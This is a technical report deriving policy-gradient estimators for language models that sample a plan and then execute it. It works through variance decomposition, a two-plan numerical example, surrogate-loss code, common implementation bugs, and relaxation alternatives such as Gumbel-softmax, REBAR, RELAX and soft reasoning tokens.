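# Policy gradients for models that sample a plan and then act on it: derivation, variance and stable training

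## The two-level policy and the quantity to estimate

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. Policy gradient methods choose this adjustment by estimating, from sampled outputs, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Ronald Williams published the first of these methods, REINFORCE, in 1992. OpenAI applied a descendant of it to language models at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, and developers now routinely use such methods to train models that solve mathematics problems, write programs and operate software tools.

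Many of these models first write a plan, such as a list of sub-questions or a set of specifications for a program's functions. The same model, or another one, then follows the plan to produce an answer. This split is usually meant for long tasks. According to the Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a long task takes a system through a very large number of states, with many chances to make a mistake or get stuck, and a good plan turns it into several easier tasks. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to train a planner that assigns work to as many as 100 sub-agents in its Kimi K2.5 system, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

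### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate an output, the model repeatedly samples a token and appends it to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old state with that token appended. The policy, which is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. Appending a token is deterministic, so in plain text generation all the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

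Write $x$ for the problem and $y$ for an output of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A training program can use this product to compute the probability of any text the model has written, however long, so we can treat a complete plan as one choice instead of a hundred small ones.

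The reward $r(x,y)$ is usually given once, at the end. For a mathematics problem, it is commonly 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For programming, *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) gives a program 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. Intermediate tokens receive no separate reward, so the reward doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

Training then consists of gradient ascent on the expected reward, which is the average over all the outputs the model might produce, each weighted by its probability. Call that average $J$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ lists how fast $J$ changes as each parameter changes, and one training step moves the parameters a small distance along it:

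$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. The parameters have no influence on the answer checker. They affect $J$ only by making some outputs more probable and others less.

### Planner, executor and plan value

The planner is the policy that samples a plan $z$ given the problem $x$, with probability $\pi(z\mid x)$. The executor is the policy that samples an execution $y$ given the problem and the plan, with probability $\pi(y\mid x,z)$. An execution can be a written answer, a program or a series of actions. The literature has no settled word for $z$. The Stanford slides alone list subgoals, subtasks, skills, options and high-level actions. This report uses "plan" for all of them.

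The objective is the expected reward of the whole procedure:

$$J=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,q(z),\qquad q(z)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,r(x,y).$$

The inner quantity $q(z)$ is the plan value, the average reward earned by executions of plan $z$. With a 0/1 reward, it is the executor's success rate when given that plan. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) reward their planner with exactly this quantity. Training also averages $J$ over many problems, but the formulas are the same for a single $x$, so the notation omits that average.

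When the executor uses tools, $y$ also contains text that no model sampled. In the search agent of *Plan Before Search* (2026), retrieved documents make up 76.1% of the tokens in an attempt. The search engine determines the probabilities for that part of $y$, and $q(z)$ averages over the documents it might return.

How useful a plan is depends on the executor. The same advice may help a capable model and do nothing for a weak one. Liu's course notes, *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a plan can be too abstract for the executor to carry out reliably, or so detailed that the planner has nearly solved the original problem already. In the formula for $J$, a plan contributes only through what the executor achieves with it, and there is no separate term for how sensible the plan sounds.

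### Why samples have to stand in for the sum

Both sums run over every possible text, and there are too many to enumerate. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner whose plans were short, averaging 136 tokens near the end of training. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a fairly typical size, there are about $10^{704}$ strings of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, about $10^{41}$ plans would remain. Each would need its own sum over executions, with a run of the answer checker for every term.

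Monte Carlo estimation replaces the sum by an average over random draws. Sample $M$ plans from the planner, sample $K$ executions of each, score them all and take the mean:

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_{ik}).$$

The model samples plans according to their probabilities, so an unweighted average over the samples estimates the exact probability-weighted sum. Averaging the rewards of the $K$ executions of a single plan estimates that plan's value in the same way. Sampled rewards are just numbers, so we cannot get the gradient by differentiating them with respect to the parameters. The log-derivative trick solves this by rewriting the gradient of an average as an average that samples can estimate.

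The quality of such an estimate depends on its bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the estimate's average over endless repetitions of the sampling procedure. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its mean, so it measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

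If a plan's executions succeed 80% of the time, the result of a single execution, 0 or 1, is an unbiased estimate of 0.8 with variance $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Averaging $K$ independent executions divides the variance by $K$. A crude predictor that returns 0.6 for every plan has no variance, but its bias for this plan is −0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. The average of four executions has the same expected squared error ($0.16/4=0.04$), so the predictor is more accurate than the average only when there are fewer than four executions.

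The accuracy of a single estimate is a poor guide for training, however, because gradient ascent takes many small steps. Errors from an unbiased gradient estimate tend to cancel over those steps, while a bias can push the parameters the same wrong way every time. This is a reason to tolerate some noise, but a very noisy gradient needs small steps or large batches, which both take more computation. Yang and colleagues describe the sampled return that REINFORCE uses in place of a true expected value as "unbiased but high-variance", and much of the engineering in this area aims to lower the variance without adding much bias.

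### Which parameters move

The objective has the same form whether the planner and the executor are one model or two. Only the set of trainable parameters differs. We denote the planner's parameters by $\theta$ and the executor's by $\phi$.

When the planner is trained and the executor is frozen, $\phi$ never changes. Each plan therefore keeps the same value throughout training, and the planner's task is to find plans with high value. Han and colleagues train a model this way to write reasoning that a fixed model turns into code or an answer. *E³-Orch* (2026), whose planner delegates work to other agents and tools, treats the frozen executors as part of the environment. Mathematically, a frozen language model is equivalent to a search engine here, because its behavior affects the reward but its parameters receive no gradient.

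The drawback is that the planner adapts to the values its plans have under one executor, and those values may change when a newer model replaces that executor. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, raise a version of this problem for planners that also choose a worker model for each subtask, where a strategy learned on one pool of workers does not carry over to unfamiliar workers.

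When both models are trained, $\theta$ and $\phi$ both change, and the value of a plan drifts as the executor learns. A plan that is useless early in training may be excellent later. Decugis and colleagues limit this drift by training two copies of one language model in turn. They train the copy that breaks a program into functions for 30,000 steps while the copy that writes the functions stays fixed, then train the writer for 30,000 steps while the other copy stays fixed. Each phase therefore resembles the problem with one model frozen.

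In the remaining arrangement, a single model writes both the plan and its execution, so $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same parameters. Any update meant to improve the planning therefore also changes the execution, which can get better or worse. The agent in *Plan Before Search*, for example, writes a block of ordered sub-questions before its first search and then carries out the searches itself. Its plan is under 3% of the tokens in an attempt.

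The planner and executor can share parameters without sharing a context. *CoDA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles but starts each execution from a fresh prompt containing only the subtask, and gives the planner a condensed result instead of the raw documents. A system can also change its plan during an attempt. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model can replace its current subgoal at any turn.

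Some systems are intermediate between using one model and using two. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes a planner and an answerer that share an 8-billion-parameter base model but have separate adapters, which are small sets of additional trainable parameters. Training updates the planner's adapter first and then the answerer's, so the algebra is closer to that of two models even though the two roles share most of their parameters.

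The Stanford slides report "no conclusive empirical comparison (yet)" of separate planning and acting policies with a single policy that writes out its plan before acting. They note that the single policy can benefit from the same supervision, but may be too slow for tasks that need many actions a second, such as robot control.

### A two-plan example

A problem small enough to solve exactly makes it possible to check every estimator against the right answer. Suppose that for some problem the planner can write only two plans, A and B. It samples A with probability $p=0.25$ and B with probability 0.75. One trainable number $s$, called a logit, controls the choice through the logistic function:

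$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx-1.10.$$

A logit can take any real value, and raising it raises the probability of A. The executor is frozen. Executions of A succeed 80% of the time and executions of B 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so $q(A)=0.8$ and $q(B)=0.4$. The objective is

$$J=0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.4=0.5.$$

For a general $p$ it is $J=0.4+0.4p$. Training should therefore push $p$ upward, and with this executor no planner can get beyond 0.8.

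Now let the planner sample one plan and the executor run it once. The reward is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which gives it a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Chance enters twice, once in the draw of the plan and once in its execution. The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_z\big(q(z)\big)}_{\text{between plans}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid z)\big]}_{\text{within plans}}.$$

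The between-plan term is the variance that would remain if every plan always earned exactly its value. The within-plan term is the variance of the reward for a given plan, averaged over plans. For a 0/1 reward, the variance for a given plan is $q(z)(1-q(z))$, which is 0.16 for A and 0.24 for B.

| Plan | Probability | Plan value | Share of J | Between plans | Within plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
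| A | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.0225 | 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.0075 | 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

So the choice of plan accounts for 0.03 of the variance, and chance in carrying out the plan accounts for the other 0.22, or 88%. The planner needs to learn that A is better than B, but a single reward is weak evidence of that. Although B is the worse plan, 60% of successful attempts used it, because the planner samples it three times as often as A.

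Averaging the rewards from several runs of the same plan reduces the 0.22 but not the 0.03. Drawing more plans reduces both. A gradient estimate multiplies each reward by the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text. The score is also random, so the variance of the estimate will not be 0.25, but the same law splits it into a part from drawing the plan and a part from executing it.

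## Deriving the gradient for plans and executions

The log-derivative trick works because a training program can differentiate the probability of each text the model writes, even though it cannot differentiate sampled rewards.

### The log-derivative identity

Start with a single level, where a model writes an output $y$ and receives the reward $r(x,y)$. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

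The gradient of a finite sum is the sum of the gradients, and $r$ does not depend on $\theta$. As Maddison, Mnih and Teh point out in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), the resulting sum isn't an expectation, because each term contains the gradient of a probability instead of the probability itself. We therefore can't estimate it in this form by averaging over samples from the model.

The derivative of a logarithm repairs this. Since $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, we can write $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and substitute:

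$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each term is now weighted by its probability again, so we can estimate the gradient by sampling many outputs, multiplying each output's score by its reward, and averaging the results. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the score of the whole text is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

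According to Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, the derivation requires the probability to change continuously with the parameters, but the reward may jump from one output to the next, so it can be a pass/fail test. Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates one raw number per token and divides by the total. The resulting probabilities are smooth and never exactly zero, so dividing by $\pi_\theta$ is safe.

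The derivation below also needs the fact that a score averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. This is why subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient.

### One term for the plan, one for the execution

For a plan followed by an execution, the sampled object is the pair $(z,y)$, with probability $\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$. The logarithm splits the product, and the gradient becomes

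$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{plan term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{execution term}}.$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the gradient in this form in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, where $z$ is a reasoning trace and $y$ is a final answer.

If a search engine or another tool adds text during the attempt, the tool's probabilities of producing that text are further factors in the product. They don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and we can compute it without knowing them. In practice, the program leaves the tool's text out of the sum of token scores, although the model still reads it.

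The plan term has a second form. Once the plan is fixed, its score is a constant, so we can average over executions first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_y[r\mid z]\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[q(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big].$$

The same argument works for any random estimate $\hat q$ whose average, for each given plan, is $q(z)$. A single reward qualifies, as does the mean reward of $K$ executions. A learned predictor usually doesn't, because it will be too high for some plans and too low for others. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because it multiplies a score that averages to zero.

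This replacement does not work in the execution term. With $q(z)$ as the weight, every execution of a plan gets the same credit, and the term averages to $q(z)\times0=0$ over executions. A program that weights both terms by the mean of $K$ rewards makes nearly the same mistake. Each execution's own reward contributes only $1/K$ of its value to that mean, so the average executor gradient shrinks by a factor of $K$, while much of the noise remains.

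Sometimes $q(z)$ can be exact. If only one answer string $y^*$ counts as correct, the plan value is the probability of that string, $\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$. One pass of the model over the known answer computes it, with no sampling of answers. Zhou and colleagues train on

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

and prove that a single-sample estimate of it has no more variance than one that also samples the answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove the corresponding result for a version with baselines. Both proofs rest on Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces an estimate by its average over part of the randomness. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the explicit use of this method in language-model training as only just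 beginning.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Zhou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, against 65.9% for the same base model trained with a second language model as the answer checker. The advantage was half a point at 4 billion parameters, and at 1.7 billion their model scored slightly lower than the comparison. These results are weak evidence about variance alone, because the comparison run also used a different reward, with penalties for format and length. The method also requires a single correct string. Tang and colleagues note that when many phrasings are correct, the program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them, which would take a lot of computation if it is possible at all.

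### Checking the gradient by hand

In the running example, the logit $s$ gives plan A probability $p=0.25$, and the executor is frozen. The score of plan A is $\frac{d}{ds}\log p=1-p=0.75$, and the score of plan B is $\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-p)=-p=-0.25$.

| Plan | Probability | Score | Plan value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.4 | −0.075 |
| Sum | | | | 0.075 |

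The sum simplifies to $p(1-p)\,(q(A)-q(B))=0.25\times0.75\times(0.8-0.4)=0.075$. Differentiating $J=0.4+0.4p$ directly, with $dp/ds=p(1-p)=0.1875$, gives the same result, $dJ/ds=0.4\times0.1875=0.075$. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises $p$ from 0.25 to about 0.264 and $J$ from 0.5 to about 0.506.

Half of the individual samples fail and contribute zero. In 30%, plan B succeeds and contributes −0.25, which makes the worse plan more probable. In the remaining 20%, plan A succeeds and contributes +0.75. Updates toward B are therefore more common than updates toward A, and the average favors A only because each update toward A is three times as large.

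The variance of a single-sample estimate is 0.126, so its standard deviation (0.354) is nearly five times the true gradient. Replacing the reward with the exact $q(z)$ lowers the variance by 27%, to 0.092. This reduction is much smaller than the 88% of the reward's variance that came from chance in execution. Most of the remaining noise comes from which plan the planner drew.

### Frozen, separate and shared parameters

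If the executor is frozen, its log-probability doesn't depend on any trainable parameter, so the execution term is zero and the plan term is the whole gradient. Calculating this gradient doesn't require the executor's probabilities, so the executor can be a commercial model that returns only text. However, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), who worked on simulated robots, warn in *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that keeping low-level skills fixed can considerably limit final performance on a new task.

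If the planner and executor are separate models and both learn, each receives its own term:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[q(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big],\qquad \nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

With shared parameters, the gradient is the sum of both terms. The product rule shows the same thing from another side:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z q_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(z).$$

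The parameters affect both how often the model picks each plan and the expected reward given that plan. The second sum is the execution term, which accounts for the change in expected reward.

When a model writes its plan and answer in one continuous text, ordinary REINFORCE already includes both terms because it sums the scores of all the tokens. The split matters when the program weights the two parts differently, for example by using the mean reward over several executions for the plan and each execution's own reward for that execution. It also matters when the two parts have different contexts. In CoDA, each execution starts from a fresh prompt, so the program has to compute the execution's log-probability from that prompt, not from the planner's longer history.

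### A loss for automatic differentiation

Deep-learning libraries compute gradients by differentiating a scalar loss, so the program needs a loss whose gradient is the estimator above. Schulman and colleagues call this a surrogate loss. For each sampled item, it contains the log-probability of the item times the rewards that come after it, with those rewards held constant. For $M$ plans and $K$ executions of each:

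```
loss = 0
repeat M times:
    z = sample(planner, x)
    for k = 1..K:
        y[k] = sample(executor, x, z)
        r[k] = stop_gradient(reward(x, y[k]))
    q_hat = mean(r)
    loss -= q_hat * logprob(planner, z given x) / M
    for k = 1..K:                        # omit if the executor is frozen
        loss -= r[k] * logprob(executor, y[k] given x, z) / (M*K)
backpropagate(loss)
```

The minus signs are there because optimizers minimize. Each `logprob` is a sum over the tokens the model itself wrote. The function `stop_gradient` passes a number through unchanged but gives it a gradient of zero. According to *DiCE* (2018), treating the sampled rewards as fixed removes their dependence on the parameters.

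`stop_gradient` has no effect on a reward from an external checker, because that reward has no gradient. It is essential when the model computes the reward itself, as with the exact answer probability $q(z)$. Without it, differentiating $q(z)\log\pi(z\mid x)$ gives the correct plan term plus an unwanted term, $\log\pi(z\mid x)\,\nabla q(z)$. For a 136-token plan whose tokens each have probability one half, $\log\pi(z\mid x)$ is about −94, so this term would push the probability of the correct answer down with a weight of 94.

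The average reward is the number to watch during training, because the value of this loss has no meaning of its own and a fall in it is not a sign of progress. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) advises against reporting or monitoring the loss. Running the code on a problem with a known answer is a better way to check it. On the two-plan example, 100,000 single-sample gradients should average 0.075, with a standard error of about 0.001.

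The program also has to locate the end of the plan, which is awkward because a tokenizer may merge a closing bracket with whatever follows it. Swapping in the reference answer can then change the tokens at the boundary. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the reasoning trace just before the closing bracket of the answer tag. When they split the text at the visible tag instead, training became unstable.

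### Two errors that can go unnoticed

A common error is to drop the plan term. Training code usually computes the loss over the response and excludes the prompt. If the plan is part of the executor's prompt, the code also excludes the plan's tokens, and a separate planner gets a gradient of 0 instead of 0.075.

The reward can still rise. Suppose the executor in the example is trainable and has one logit for its success rate under each plan. The gradient is $0.25\times0.8\times0.2=0.04$ for plan A's logit and $0.75\times0.4\times0.6=0.18$ for plan B's. Training improves the execution of both plans, mostly that of the worse plan, B, while the planner keeps choosing A a quarter of the time. Checking the planner's gradient would reveal the bug even though the reward curve would not.

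The other error occurs when one model both plans and executes, and the code treats its plan as fixed input. All the parameters now receive a gradient, so even that check passes. But the gradient includes only the parameters' effect on execution, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose raising a shared parameter by a small amount raises the planner's logit by the same amount and lowers both of the executor's logits by a quarter of that amount. The full gradient is $0.075-0.25\times(0.04+0.18)=0.020$, so training should raise the parameter. Without the plan term, the gradient is −0.055, so training lowers the parameter.

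Leaving out the execution term is a mistake only if the executor is supposed to learn. VR-CLI, a method from 2025, rewards reasoning according to how probable it makes a known good completion. Tang and colleagues argue that its update optimizes that probability only partially, because it has no term for the completion itself. When a frozen model supplies the probability, however, there is no such term to add.

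### Where the estimator came from

Researchers in several fields found the estimator independently, which is why it has more than one name. Niculae and colleagues trace the score-function estimator to Reuven Rubinstein's 1976 work. Peter Glynn's 1990 paper on simulated systems is the usual reference for the name "likelihood ratio", and Williams named it REINFORCE.

The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, extended the idea to tasks with many steps. It weights each action's score by the action's value, the expected reward after taking it. The plan value $q(z)$ is the action value of choosing plan $z$, so the second form of the plan term is a special case of this theorem.

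*Hierarchical Policy Gradient Algorithms*, published by Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan in 2003, applies policy gradients to a hierarchy. A designer splits the task into subtasks, each with its own policy, performance measure and gradient, whereas the two-term gradient differentiates a single objective for the whole system. Their method converges to a "recursively local optimal policy", where each subtask is locally optimal for its own measure, but the combination may still be poor overall. On a small taxi problem, it reached the same performance as MAXQ-Q, a hierarchical method that learns values, but more slowly. They had expected the slower learning because policy gradient estimates have high variance.

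Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, went back to a single objective. It differentiates the total reward with respect to the low-level policies and the rule for when to switch between them.

Li and colleagues derived manager and sub-policy terms much like the ones above, but presented them as an approximation. They treated the manager's choice as hidden, so the probability of the actions was a sum over all the skills the manager might have picked, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't separate into manager and sub-policy terms. They showed that the error becomes small when different skills rarely produce the same action. The two-term estimate is unbiased even without that condition, because the manager's choice is a sampled variable that the program records. A language model's plan is also recorded, as text.

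Schulman and colleagues gave the general rule in 2015. In any computation that mixes sampling with differentiable steps, each sampled variable contributes its score times the losses it influences to the gradient, and backpropagation computes the gradients through the differentiable steps. The plan and execution terms follow directly from this rule.

### Summing over every plan

High variance is a good reason to look for alternatives. If the planner chooses from a short list, the simplest is to skip sampling plans and compute

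$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z q(z)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid x).$$

Summing exactly over the plans removes all the noise from drawing them and adds no bias. In the example, running each plan once gives the estimate $0.1875\,(r_A-r_B)$, which has a variance of 0.014. Sampling two plans independently and running each once also takes two executions, but the variance is 0.063, about 4.5 times as large. Maddison and colleagues say that exact summation is always the better choice when it is computationally feasible.

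Niculae and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much this can matter. One player sees 16 images, picks one, and sends a single code word from a vocabulary of 256, and the other player has to identify the image. The best method based on sampling succeeded 55.36% of the time. Summing over all 256 words raised this to 93.37% but required 256 runs of the receiving model for each example. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that gives most options a probability of exactly zero, reduced the average to 3.13 runs with 93.35% success.

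A planner could use exact summation if it picks one of eight worker models or one of five named strategies, but not if it writes free text. Even for a single token, *The Weakest Link* (2026) calls an exact expectation over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens typically intractable. Sparsemax would leave fewer tokens to sum over, but existing language models use softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability.

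The sum-and-sample estimator adds up the most probable options exactly and draws a sample from the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased. It works well when a few options hold most of the probability, which is rarely true of written plans. Even if the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 90%, a 136-token plan would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-7}$, so summing over the top hundred plans would cover almost none of the total probability.

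### Relaxing the choice of plan

Another family of methods makes the sampled choice differentiable, which is easy for continuous variables. For example, a normal random number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can be written as $\mu+\sigma u$, where $u$ is standard normal noise. The sample is then a differentiable function of the parameters, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the reward with respect to them. This is called the reparameterization trick, or pathwise estimator. Schulman and colleagues note that it tends to have lower variance than the score-function estimator, whose variance often grows linearly with the number of sampled dimensions.

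Discrete choices have a similar construction, the Gumbel-max trick. It adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each option, then picks the option with the largest total. This selects each option with exactly its original probability. But the choice is a step function of the parameters. A small change in them usually leaves it the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

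Maddison and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a softmax:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $g_i$ is the noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. The result is a blend of the options, with weights that sum to 1. They called its distribution Concrete, and other researchers introduced the same construction as Gumbel-softmax. As $\tau$ falls toward zero, the blend approaches a single choice, but the gradients become either tiny or unstable. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients of a different objective.

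In the two-plan example, the relaxed gradient is biased even if the reward for a blend with weight $w$ on plan A is $0.4+0.4w$, a straight line between the two plan values. At $\tau=1$ the relaxed gradient averages 0.059, which is 21% below the true 0.075, and more samples will not close the gap. The linear reward is also only an assumption. The relaxed gradient depends on the rewards for blends that the planner will never produce, while the true gradient depends only on the plan values, 0.8 and 0.4.

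Straight-through estimators avoid blends in the forward pass by computing the reward from a discrete choice, but they differentiate as if the choice had been soft. The gradient estimate is still biased, and with the straight-line reward, the Gumbel version at $\tau=1$ again gives 0.059.

Both methods need the gradient of the reward with respect to the plan. Struminsky, Gadetsky and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces*, add that the rest of the system has to accept relaxed samples, which is hard to arrange when a discrete choice controls which branch of a program runs. Most planning systems have this problem, because a plan determines which searches to make or which functions to write, and a system cannot run 60% of one search query and 40% of another. Even without tools, the executor samples discrete tokens and the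 checker returns 0 or 1, so the chain of derivatives breaks at two more points after the plan. The exact answer probability is an exception because it is a smooth function of the vectors that represent the plan's tokens.

REBAR (2017) and RELAX (2018) keep the low variance of relaxation and remove the bias. They start from the score-function estimator, subtract an approximation $c$ of the reward, and add its contribution back:

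$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-c)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big].$$

The relaxation supplies a low-variance estimate of the second part. The noisy first part adds little variance when $c$ follows the reward closely, and the full estimate stays unbiased even when $c$ is poor. REBAR computes $c$ by evaluating the reward on a relaxed sample, so the reward must be differentiable on relaxed samples. RELAX instead trains a separate differentiable network as $c$, so the real reward can be any function.

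Niculae and colleagues point out that both methods need a deterministic link between the relaxed sample and the discrete one. This link exists for a single choice from a list, but not for structured objects in general. A written plan is a long chain of choices in which each token changes the probabilities of the next, so the relaxed version would have to feed blends of tokens back into the planner as input. RELAX would also need a network that predicts reward from a plan, and it would be simpler to use that network as a baseline.

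| Method | Needs | Bias | Variance | Use for written plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function (REINFORCE) | Samples, log-probabilities, rewards | None | High | Yes |
| Exact sum | The value of every plan | None | None from drawing plans | Only for a short list |
| Sum-and-sample | Values of the likeliest plans, plus a sample of the rest | None | Lower if a few plans dominate | Little gain |
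| Gumbel-softmax | A differentiable reward and an executor that accepts blends | Yes, less at low temperature | Low, unstable near zero temperature | Rarely |
| Straight-through | The slope of the reward at a discrete plan | Yes | Usually low | Rarely |
| REBAR | A reward that is differentiable on blends | None | Low if the relaxed reward is close | Rarely |
| RELAX | A trained, differentiable stand-in for the reward | None | Low if the stand-in is accurate | Possible, but complicated |

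Even where relaxation applies, it isn't clearly better than score-function methods. Maddison and colleagues compared Concrete gradients with VIMCO, a score-function method that uses several samples to reduce variance, and each performed better on some of the tests.

### Soft reasoning tokens

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models whose intermediate reasoning is not text. At each step, the model takes a weighted average of its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside it, and feeds this "soft token" back in as its next input. After a number of these steps, it writes its answer in ordinary text. The reasoning is a relaxed plan, and because the model accepts blended embeddings as input, this approach avoids one of the obstacles above.

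The soft steps are a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt, so in principle the program could backpropagate through all of them. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, explain why this is unattractive. The memory cost is large, and an earlier system that did it, Coconut, was limited to six reasoning steps. They add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each soft token instead and use REINFORCE. The noisy vector $\tilde h_t$ then has a log-probability density of

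$$\log\pi(\tilde h_t\mid \tilde h_{<t})=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert\tilde h_t-h_t\rVert^2+\text{constant},$$

where $h_t$ is the soft token before the noise. Their loss multiplies the reward by the log-density of the reasoning plus the log-probability of the answer. These are the plan term and the execution term again, with a continuous plan.

They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with reasoning hundreds of tokens long. These models matched ordinarily trained ones on single-attempt accuracy and were more likely to succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Training with soft tokens and then letting the model reason in normal text worked best. This is encouraging for planning, because text plans can be given to any executor.

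Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, put the noise elsewhere. A model has far more tokens than embedding dimensions, so many different changes in the token probabilities could explain the same shift in a soft token, and noise on the embedding doesn't show which probabilities deserve credit. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and treat the noise as the action. If $g_i$ now stands for the noisy log-probability of token $i$, its log-density is

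$$-(g_i-\log p_i)-\exp\big(-(g_i-\log p_i)\big).$$

Every token in the vocabulary then receives a gradient at every step. Tokens that happened to get favorable noise in successful attempts become more probable.

The baseline was GRPO, a common variant of REINFORCE that scores each output against others sampled for the same problem. On models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO raised average accuracy by a negligible 0.13 percentage points with one attempt and by 2.19 points with 32. Zheng and colleagues report that adding noise to embeddings severely lowers average accuracy, but Butt and colleagues found no such loss in their experiments.

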